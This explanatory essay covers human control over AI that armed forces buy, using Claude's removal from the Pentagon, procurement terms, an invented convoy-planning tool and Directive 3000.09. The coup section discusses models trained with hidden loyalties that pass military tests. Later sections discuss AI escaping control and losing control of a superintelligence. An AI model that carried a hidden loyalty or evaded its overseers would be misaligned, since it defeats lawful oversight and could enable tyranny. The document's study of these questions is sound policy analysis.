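# Human control over advanced AI built and bought for defence

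## What governments buy, and what controlling it means

Human control over military AI means that people with lawful authority can direct an AI system used in a defence organisation, limit what it does, change it and stop it. Armed forces have long bought equipment from private firms, but with AI they increasingly buy a product that the seller keeps changing after the sale and may run on its own computers.

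American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) agreed with other companies to bring more AI onto its classified networks. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, according to the German broadcaster DW. At the end of August, the Pentagon added two more commercial models to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already offered Google's (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

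Much of these models' work is reading and summarising. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, described Claude as the military used it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. Kahn said it sat on top of other software and had no connection to anything that could issue a weapon command. That makes it part of a decision-support system, which proposes targets, plans or assessments and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated.

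In an invented case, a division headquarters plans its supply convoys with a software tool. Each evening the tool reads the day's intelligence reports, proposes three routes, and lists enemy positions along each route that artillery might strike first. Officers then choose from these options. One Tuesday night, a newer version of the model inside the tool replaces the old one. On Wednesday evening the screen looks the same, but the routes are different and the list of positions is longer. Who chose the change, who tested it, who could have refused it, and who can reverse it?

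### Models, weights and versions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all began as large language models. A developer trains such a model on an enormous amount of data until it can produce useful text, computer code or, when connected to the right software, actions. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. Everyone else depends on someone who has both.

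Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) mentions a version for military customers, Defense Llama, from the contractor Scale AI. Meta cannot take back a copy from a military server, though it can decide not to publish the weights of its next model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so a ministry that wants those models needs the developer's cooperation for every version.

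Weights do not change by themselves. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic cannot patch it the way software firms patch ordinary programs. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one, so updating the convoy tool means switching to a different model. The new model may be better on average but worse at the one thing the headquarters relies on, such as telling a farm track from a road that can carry a loaded truck.

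When a model is replaced, users also have to learn the new one's faults. People who work with a model for months find out which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. When the Pentagon began replacing Claude with other companies' models, Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Moving to a newer version from the same developer is a smaller change, but it can cause the same problem, especially if nobody tells staff that the model has changed.

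### From the developer to the unit

A model usually passes through three companies before a military unit uses it. The developer trains it. A cloud or software company hosts it, which means running the computers it works on. A contractor builds it into a tool with maps, databases and user accounts. One company may fill two of these roles.

Anthropic needed Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon to get Claude onto classified networks. The two were among the few companies accredited for Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security grade for classified data, and Fortune (2026) attributes Claude's place on those networks to the 2024 deal with them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that November that customers could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform through a service that Amazon manages. Anthropic describes the same division of labour, in which it supplies special "Claude Gov" models for national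 security customers, Amazon provides the infrastructure, and Palantir fits Claude into the daily work of military users.

A ministry can depend heavily on a developer's model while a contract between the developer and another company sets part of what the ministry may ask of the developer. When a Pentagon official complained in 2026 about an Anthropic executive's questions over a military operation, the terms of service at issue were in a contract between Anthropic and a prime contractor.

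In the convoy case, the officers may never have dealt with the developer. Any of the three companies could have chosen Tuesday night for the switch to the new version. The developer might have retired the old version, the cloud company might have moved all its customers to the new one, or an engineer at the contractor might have changed one line in a settings file.

### On the supplier's computers or on a closed network

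How much power the chain gives a supplier depends on where the model runs. (A supplier here is any company that provides the model, software or service, directly or through another contractor.)

When a supplier runs the model as a service, users send their prompts (the text or data they submit) to the supplier's computers, which send back the answers. The supplier can record prompts, put filters around the model, replace it with another, or close the account. A contract can forbid some of this, but the supplier still has the technical ability to do it. Anthropic's ordinary commercial service has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable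 for the agency's work.

The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can do very little with a Claude model once it is on a closed Pentagon network. The company cannot see the prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy, the contractual list of uses it forbids, still applies, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version themselves before it goes into operation. These findings rest largely on Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut, and they cover one supplier. Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, deployment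 methods and security levels differ between Pentagon workspaces.

The developer keeps some influence even under closed hosting, because the copied weights carry whatever training put into them. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The developer also makes the next version. Anthropic said it has no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A ministry can keep old weights running for years if its contract allows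 it, but its model will fall further behind the ones everyone else has.

Control of the off switch moves to whoever operates the computers, which on a closed network may be a cloud company rather than the ministry.

Government-run access can also be less useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Users of GenAI.mil could not connect the model to other software or build agents with it.

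Who tested the change to the convoy tool depends almost entirely on how the model is hosted. If the supplier runs the service, the new model could reach the headquarters before anyone in the military had tried it. On a closed network of the kind the court described, the Pentagon would have to approve that version first. It would still be unclear whether the testers tried the new model inside the convoy tool, with real routes and reports, or only on a general set of questions.

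### Five kinds of control

People who argue about control of military AI often mean different things by it, and a government can have one kind and lack another.

Control over force means that a person with authority decides, with enough time and information, whether to use force and against whom. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, as when an officer must approve every artillery strike on the convoy tool's list. A human "on the loop" watches the system act and can intervene, as when the guns work through the list unless the officer calls a halt. Neither arrangement guarantees much control by itself, which is why diplomats and lawyers speak of *meaningful* human control. An officer with forty positions to approve in six minutes is in the loop but has hardly any control over force. The overnight change makes this worse if the officer assumes that Wednesday's list is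 as reliable as Monday's. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency of operators to hand too much over to machines), expected a slightly higher risk of it in the first weeks with a new model.

Control over an AI system is the practical ability to stop it, freeze a version, go back to an earlier one, or replace the system. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, argues that the government should secure the right and the technical means to do all this before it deploys any AI that a mission depends on, and should also be able to continue essential operations if its relationship with the vendor fails. That last demand is probably the hardest to meet. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple. The rest is slow, because staff must undo each integration separately and the replacement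 needs its own security approvals. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, just after that deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the move of classified work was about 90% complete and called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

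Going back one version should be much easier than changing suppliers, if someone has prepared for it. In the convoy case, someone must have kept the old weights, the old version's security approval must still be valid, and the contractor's tool must still work with that version. If the developer ran the model on its own computers and has since retired the old version, the headquarters can switch the tool off but cannot restore Monday's version.

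Control over permitted uses is the power to decide what people may do with a model, whether by law, order, contract or company policy. A supplier can forbid certain uses in its usage policy. A ministry can insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. This control can exist entirely on paper, as the closed Claude network shows. It can also change overnight if a new version of the model comes with new terms that staff at the headquarters have not read.

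Control over model behaviour means having good grounds to expect that a model will do what its authorised users intend, including when nobody is testing it. No contract clause or order can create those grounds. The division might have a perfect off switch, a tested way to restore the previous version and full legal freedom to use the tool as it likes, and still not know why Wednesday's list is longer. The new model may have found positions that the old one missed, or it may be mistaking tractors for positions.

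Public oversight is the ability of legislatures, courts, inspectors and citizens to learn how the military uses AI and to change that use. Suppose one of the new positions turns out to be a farmhouse with a family in it. An inspector would want to know which version of the model proposed the strike, what data it had used, who approved the strike and how long they took. If the tool doesn't record its versions, the inspector may never learn that it changed on Tuesday.

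### What a purchase can settle in advance

Most of the power to refuse or reverse a change comes from decisions made long before it, during procurement, the process by which a military buys what it needs. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), divides procurement into six phases: assessing the operational need; specifying technical requirements; exploring suppliers and inviting bids; evaluating, negotiating and selecting; managing the contract and delivery; and review. For AI, the phases often overlap and repeat.

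In the traditional cycle, a ministry buys a finished product. It specifies an aircraft, for example, then tests the one it receives and accepts it. Some militaries are now considering "AI as a service", in which the supplier provides a capability and continuously updates it, usually through a cloud platform. Under that model, the convoy tool's overnight change is part of what the ministry paid for, and a test at delivery covers only the first version.

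Testing each version helps, but less than it does for an aircraft or a missile, which behaves predictably enough for engineers to measure and repeat its performance. Formal proofs of reliability are hard to apply to machine learning, so engineers rely on simulations and trials, which Goussac and Boulanin say give only a partial picture of how a system might fail. When engineers find a failure, its cause can be hard to locate because nobody can fully explain how the model got from its input to its answer.

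A ministry can write its requirements into the contract while it still has bargaining power. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. For the convoy tool, the ministry could require two weeks' notice of any new model, a trial of it on the division's old convoy data, the right to refuse it, and storage of the previous version for a year. Without such terms, the supplier may be able to replace the model without notice and still meet the contract.

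### Who holds which lever

In the United States in 2026, these powers are spread among the defense secretary, purchasing officials, Congress and the courts. In January Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth used one memorandum to order "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Purchasing officials make the ordinary choices about suppliers and terms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its case against the Pentagon, concedes that the department may choose its contractors, negotiate its terms and manage the contracts. Congress wrote the laws under which the Pentagon can exclude a risky supplier. A Senate bill from October would require the secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Courts decide whether officials stayed within such laws, and they can disagree.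 In August the California court set aside one exclusion of Anthropic, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld another under a broader statute.

| Actor | Main levers | What it could do about the convoy tool | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approves or rejects plans and strikes; tells staff to stop using a tool | Reject Wednesday's routes and plan by hand | Rarely chooses the version and may not know that it changed |
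| Defence minister | Sets policy for all contracts; excludes a supplier | Forbid version changes without military approval | Depends on many offices to carry out the order |
| Purchasing office | Picks suppliers, negotiates terms, manages contracts | Refuse the new version, if the contract allows it | Has only the rights it negotiated, and perhaps no contract with the developer |
| Testing office | Tests versions; gives or withholds approval | Hold the new version back | Sees only part of the model's behaviour; a supplier-run service may bypass it |
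| Supplier | Trains or delivers each version; writes the usage policy; can cut off a service that it runs | Make the change, delay it or restore the old version | Cannot see or alter a copy on a closed network that others run |
| Legislature | Writes laws, grants money, demands reports | Require records of every version change | Learns late and legislates for whole classes of systems |
| Court | Upholds or sets aside official decisions; settles contract disputes | Rule on whether the change broke the contract | Must wait for someone to sue |

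The levers also work at very different speeds. A commander can stop using a tool in a minute and a supplier can change it overnight, but court review can take months. Anthropic asked the appeals court to review its exclusion on 9 March 2026 and got a decision on 25 September. The Clearinghouse case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records a request for a rehearing in October and lists the case as still open in November. By then, a convoy tool on a supplier-run service might have changed models again.

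## The argument for government control, and the objections

Commanders, ministries, suppliers, legislatures and courts each hold some of the power to refuse, change or stop a military AI system. People who want governments to hold more of it tend to reason as follows:

1. Military AI can do grave harm that is hard to undo.
2. The state answers for the force it uses, and cannot pass that duty to a machine or a company.
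3. The duty is empty if the state lacks the practical means to direct the system and stop it.
4. The state must secure those means before it buys, because design choices are costly to reverse.

Governments must therefore secure the means of control while they are still choosing what to buy. Each step of this argument can be disputed, and so can its use of the word "governments", which covers a president, a parliament and a military inspector who may want very different things from the same system.

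### Grave harm, and the cost of delay

AI systems may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and escalate conflicts through unpredictable outputs, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building, and any retaliation may also be irreversible.

Much military AI is far less dangerous than that. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) sort systems by what they do. Software that schedules vehicle maintenance is unlikely to raise any question under the law of war, while software that nominates targets almost certainly will. So the first premise holds for only part of what armies buy, and the boundary is unclear. The convoy tool, for example, plans lorry routes but also lists positions for artillery to strike.

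Some harm builds up without any single bad strike. Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI increasingly selects the data and options that reach a commander, which changes who really decides. Speed adds to the problem. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, and that some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar".

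Many people in defence would accept all this and still think delay is worse. They would argue that if an enemy finds targets in minutes and their own side takes hours, soldiers will die while testing continues. The Pentagon took this view in January 2026, when it judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment (a model whose behaviour does not quite match what its users intend). Every condition a ministry sets before a purchase can add to the delay.

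The delay depends on the condition. Keeping a copy of the old model or recording which version produced a target list takes almost no time, while a two-week trial delays use by two weeks. But an army that fields a targeting tool it cannot trust has not obviously gained on its rivals. Annett and Giordano accept that competition pushes the United States to adopt AI quickly, but add that the same pressure can make institutions less willing to evaluate it thoroughly. This reply is weaker in the middle of a war, when a unit under fire may sensibly accept a tool that often fails if the alternative fails more often.

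### What China says and does

The race objection also depends on what the rival is doing, and for the United States the rival is usually China.

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions. American and Chinese experts had already agreed on it in unofficial talks, according to Brookings (2025). A year later, Stokes (2025), a researcher at CNAS, was still urging both governments to work out how to implement and verify it.

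China's public position on other weapons is similar. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be cautious with military AI, avoid miscalculation and arms races, and make sure humans always have the final power to decide. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the dangers of such an escape.

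The Chinese military tells its own members much the same thing. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of the commission that runs the armed forces. The number of articles in which a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the two counts grew at about the same rate. Because nothing appears in the newspaper without approval, Lim treats the count as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, and draws no conclusion about what officers privately believe.

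Practice is much harder to learn about, and the best public clue is the turnover among senior commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now gone. Lim thinks Xi hopes that AI will partly make up for commanders he does not trust. If so, humans in China may keep the final say while fewer of them know how to exercise that authority. This evidence does not show how long a Chinese officer looks at a machine's target list before approving it.

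China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task), according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that Washington has not consistently behaved that way either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But a country can stay out of that race and still put AI into its drones and headquarters as fast as it can. The Belfer Center quotes Xi calling for "mastery across all core AI technologies". The race objection is therefore a fair reason to keep testing short, but a poor reason to skip controls that take no time.

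### Who answers, and who knows

The first article of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them, but companies are not parties. Sari and Evans found that in Britain the legal duties on industry are limited and mostly indirect. A company employee who helps a commander launch a disproportionate attack could face prosecution, and the government can refuse an export licence where it sees a clear risk of serious violations. But no general rule prevents a firm from designing a system that no army could lawfully use.

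Giving a task to a machine does not transfer the duty either. Sari and Evans work through an invented case from a set of training cards that a British defence laboratory helped to make. A commander follows an AI system's recommendation and orders an urgent strike. The system has relied on flawed data or flawed analysis of where civilians were, and the strike does them excessive harm. The question on the card is whether the commander or the developers are responsible.

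Sari and Evans argue that whether the commander broke the law depends on what the commander did before the strike. A commander who expected no civilian harm had to do everything feasible to check the target. If the commander expected some harm, they had to judge in good faith, on the information reasonably available, that it would not be excessive. Following the recommendation without good grounds for trusting it was unlawful, even though the designers left out any warning about the data. A commander who had good grounds and made an honest, reasonable mistake did not break the law, even though the same people died. Annett and Giordano also want responsibility to stay with the command, and worry that faster decisions will obscure it.

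The obvious objection to government control is that developers know their models' failings better than buyers do. If a developer believes, as Anthropic does, that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, a general who has never trained a model seems poorly qualified to overrule that judgement.

Sari and Evans largely grant the premise of this objection. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, they write, while the state has the legal expertise and the authority to interpret the law of war. A developer may know that its model makes more mistakes in fog, but it does not know how sure a commander must be before firing. A company that set that threshold would be deciding for the state when the state may kill. Sari and Evans ask whether a "high" level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, and report that nobody agrees. The answer also changes with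 the situation, because a headquarters choosing when to attack can check far more than a patrol that has just walked into an ambush.

They propose that the ministry work out what the law requires for particular uses, turn that into performance requirements, and explain them to companies early enough to affect the design. The companies would then build to those requirements. Neither side is well placed to do its part at present, because Britain has not yet settled much of what the law requires of military AI, and most of its AI companies are small firms, many with no lawyer on staff.

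So the developers' knowledge is a strong reason to make them disclose it, but only weakly supports letting them decide. It also counts against any ministry that overrides a warning it cannot assess. The state's duty does not oblige a company to sell. A company can turn down a contract without taking over anyone's responsibility for a war, although that gets more complicated once an army depends on its product.

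### Directing and stopping the system

Armies already use much equipment that they cannot alter. A pilot cannot rewrite the radar's software, for example, but nobody concludes that the pilot's legal duties are meaningless. Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's testing instead of validating a system themselves. Commanders can also ignore a tool they distrust. The state may therefore need good officers and a good test report more than power over the model.

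The comparison with radar works only while the model stays the same. If a supplier can replace the model overnight, as in the convoy case, the test report describes a system that is no longer in use.

Ignoring the tool is also harder than it sounds. The system on the training card frees up several staff officers' posts, so the people who could have done its work by hand may have moved elsewhere. If they are still there, checking every output slows targeting down to human speed, and Sari and Evans ask what use the system would then be. They write that acting on its outputs without checking them or having good reason to trust them would be no better than flipping a coin. An officer can reject a bad option on the screen, but would find it much harder to choose a better one that the software has filtered out.

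It doesn't follow that a government must own the model or run it on its own computers. For the convoy tool, the right contract terms and staff who still practise planning by hand might be enough. But controls have to work as fast as the harm they are meant to prevent, so a right that somebody has to enforce in court is almost useless for an autonomous weapon that picks and hits targets in seconds.

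### Before the contract or after it

Sari and Evans describe two ways AI reaches the British armed forces. Traditionally, the ministry identifies a need and companies compete to meet it. In the newer way, companies develop a product first, often with private money, and then look for a military use. Anduril, an American weapons company, advertises that it doesn't wait for customers to tell it what they need.

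By the time a government lawyer sees such a product, it may be nearly finished. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Many decision-support systems are none of these, so the ministry may never have to review them, even though their outputs help decide whom the army attacks. If a late review finds a problem, the ministry can pay for a redesign, restrict the system until it is of little use, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect calls to bend the law to grow louder the more money a ministry has already spent.

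A sceptic could answer that software is easier to change than a warship, and that a ministry cannot sensibly write requirements for something it does not yet understand. The British government recognises that its traditional procurement, designed mainly for hardware, suits AI badly. Long lists of conditions could also drive away the small firms with the best ideas.

This objection is partly right. Some design choices are easy to reverse, and a ministry may be able to bargain again when a contract comes up for renewal. Changes are usually hard because the buyer has come to depend on the product, as in the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude. To avoid that position, a buyer needs rights that let it change its mind later, including help with moving to another supplier, but it does not need to foresee every use of a model. These rights are easiest to obtain while several companies still want the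 contract.

### When the government is the danger

If a government can direct its models, switch them off, remove the supplier's restrictions and decide how the next version will behave, the people it governs have a new problem.

Rulers have always needed other people to arrest judges, read intercepted letters and drive tanks, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs many people's cooperation, and the machines will refuse only if they are trained to.

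This could happen openly. A head of state might demand unquestioning obedience from AI systems, in the name of ordinary military discipline, and later turn them on a court or an opposition party. It could also happen in secret, if someone at an AI company trained a hidden loyalty into a model that then passed the military's tests. Or a few people might have sole access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan, hack and persuade. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that the plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

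Leaving control with suppliers is not a safe alternative, because a model could have a hidden loyalty that puts a different small group within reach of the same power. But open obedience is a direct problem for the case for government control, because making a model more obedient to its authorised users also makes it less likely to refuse their orders. An "any lawful use" clause offers some protection, since a coup is unlawful, but in the first hours of a coup the person giving the orders will also be the one insisting that they are lawful.

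One remedy is to train models to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw this comparison in *The Manhattan Trap* for superintelligent systems, which they think would need principles that override their operators' instructions. The risk for a defence ministry is that such a model could also refuse a lawful order by mistake in combat, perhaps under rules that a private company wrote. Claude's built-in restrictions have already hindered government users, as the appeals court in Washington stressed.

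Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for more than one group. For a ministry, this suggests that the person who commands a system should not be able to retrain it, and that a legislature should have access to the records of both command and retraining. It also suggests that someone other than the supplier or the commander should decide which orders a model must refuse.

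The coup scenario is a forecast, and it depends on machines that can replace large numbers of armed people, which the chatbot-like Claude used by the military could not do. A milder version needs no robot soldiers. A government that wanted to watch all its citizens once needed thousands of analysts willing to read their neighbours' messages, but a language model can now read them instead. This is one reason mass surveillance of Americans is the other use Anthropic refuses to allow.

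I would not be enough, then, to say that control belongs with "the government".

The argument for public control depends on how powers are divided within the government. It still stands where courts and a legislature can restrain the executive, but without those restraints, giving the executive full command of military AI could be worse than leaving a supplier some power to limit its use.

### A state project to build superintelligence

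Government control would be fullest if the state built the most powerful systems itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in June of that year that the United States should compete fiercely to reach superintelligence first, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make the technology safe.

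Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the leader can keep control of the result if it uses enough of its lead to work on the problem, and that it will choose to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it will, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

Katzke and Futerman object to the project on its supporters' own assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that learned of the project would then have reason to attack it before it succeeded. If the project survived, its owner would have a system stronger than any army, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe. If the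 owner kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states.

They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the supporters' own assumptions make it more likely. A decisive advantage requires the system to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

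From this they conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so even fairly poor verification would be enough.

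The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. If a state thinks winning alone is worth 9, it should hold back only when *p* is above one half. If it thinks winning is worth more than 10, it should race whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The more confident a government is of controlling its superintelligence, the higher it will put that number. So Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation needs governments to think the combined dangers of war, lost control and tyranny are serious, although the two leave open how likely loss of control is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

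Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a similar warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state building advanced AI endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI, and can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters any open bid for dominance, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

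Katzke and Futerman count a rival's attack among the main dangers of a race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of one to keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan requires rivals to believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when there would be least time to negotiate.

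Neither proposal would rule out military AI in general. Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command, and they list meaningful human control of military AI among the problems that technology alone can't solve. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on all AI would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones.

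A state that built its own superintelligence would have no supplier that could cut off the service or impose a usage policy. But ownership alone would not give the state control over the system's behaviour.

### What events can test

Recent events bear on some of these premises much more than on others. The strike on the school in Minab is evidence about grave harm and about whether people with a legal duty had the time and information to fulfil it. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons shows how one state has worded the duty it cannot delegate.

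The hardest tests of the claim that a duty is empty without practical means are cases where a supplier and a government wanted different things, as with Starlink in Ukraine, Microsoft's services in Israel, and Claude at the Pentagon. Contract terms and Britain's purchasing rules show how much a buyer can secure in advance, and research on testing shows how much of a developer's knowledge the buyer can obtain. Anthropic's lawsuit and the 2027 defence bill offer some evidence on whether courts and Congress can restrain an executive that holds these powers. No events so far can settle whether machines would carry out a coup that soldiers would refuse, or whether any state could keep control of a superintelligence.

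## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment in weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But a Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would put policy on autonomous weapons into statute.

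The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that rewrote it, told reporters on the day of its release (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets out which weapons need an extra review, on top of the ordinary ones, before the Pentagon develops them. People have often misread it. A former official from the same office recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to picture a hidden stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were forbidden.

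### Who selects the target

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator watches and can override it. It calls a weapon with that kind of oversight "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may do many other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself to the target.

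A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. An officer who sends a missile after six tanks parked by a bridge has selected the targets. If the officer instead sends it after any tank of that model in the valley, the missile selects the targets.

The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used the term "human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) found the changes to the definitions problematic, but this one probably matters little by itself, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

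The directive's exclusions include mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system. Horowitz said other policies already govern cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. An operator must choose the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, though one choice can cover a whole formation. A commander can exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon beforehand by deciding where to send it, for how long and against what. The weapon then picks its own targets within those limits.

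The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Noah Tan recounts this in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The explanation is reasonable, but an officer cannot tell from the directive whether a particular arrangement is good enough.

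The rule also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status, tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and follow clear steps to switch its functions on and off.

### Testing before and after delivery

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through hardware and software checks, followed by trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and, for weapons that use AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data.

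Testing continues after the main operational trials. When engineers change a weapon's software, testers must check that its critical safety features still work as well as before and look for any new operating states. If the convoy tool were a weapon, putting its new model into service overnight without these tests would have broken the rule.

The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no number for those levels, and its glossary rules out a weapon that never fires, although that would be the safest option.

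In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that officials on Pentagon projects building AI-equipped weapons said they did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). This is a bad sign because the directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, but it does not show that a weapon skipped the directive's tests.

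### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, when a design becomes a full engineering programme. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

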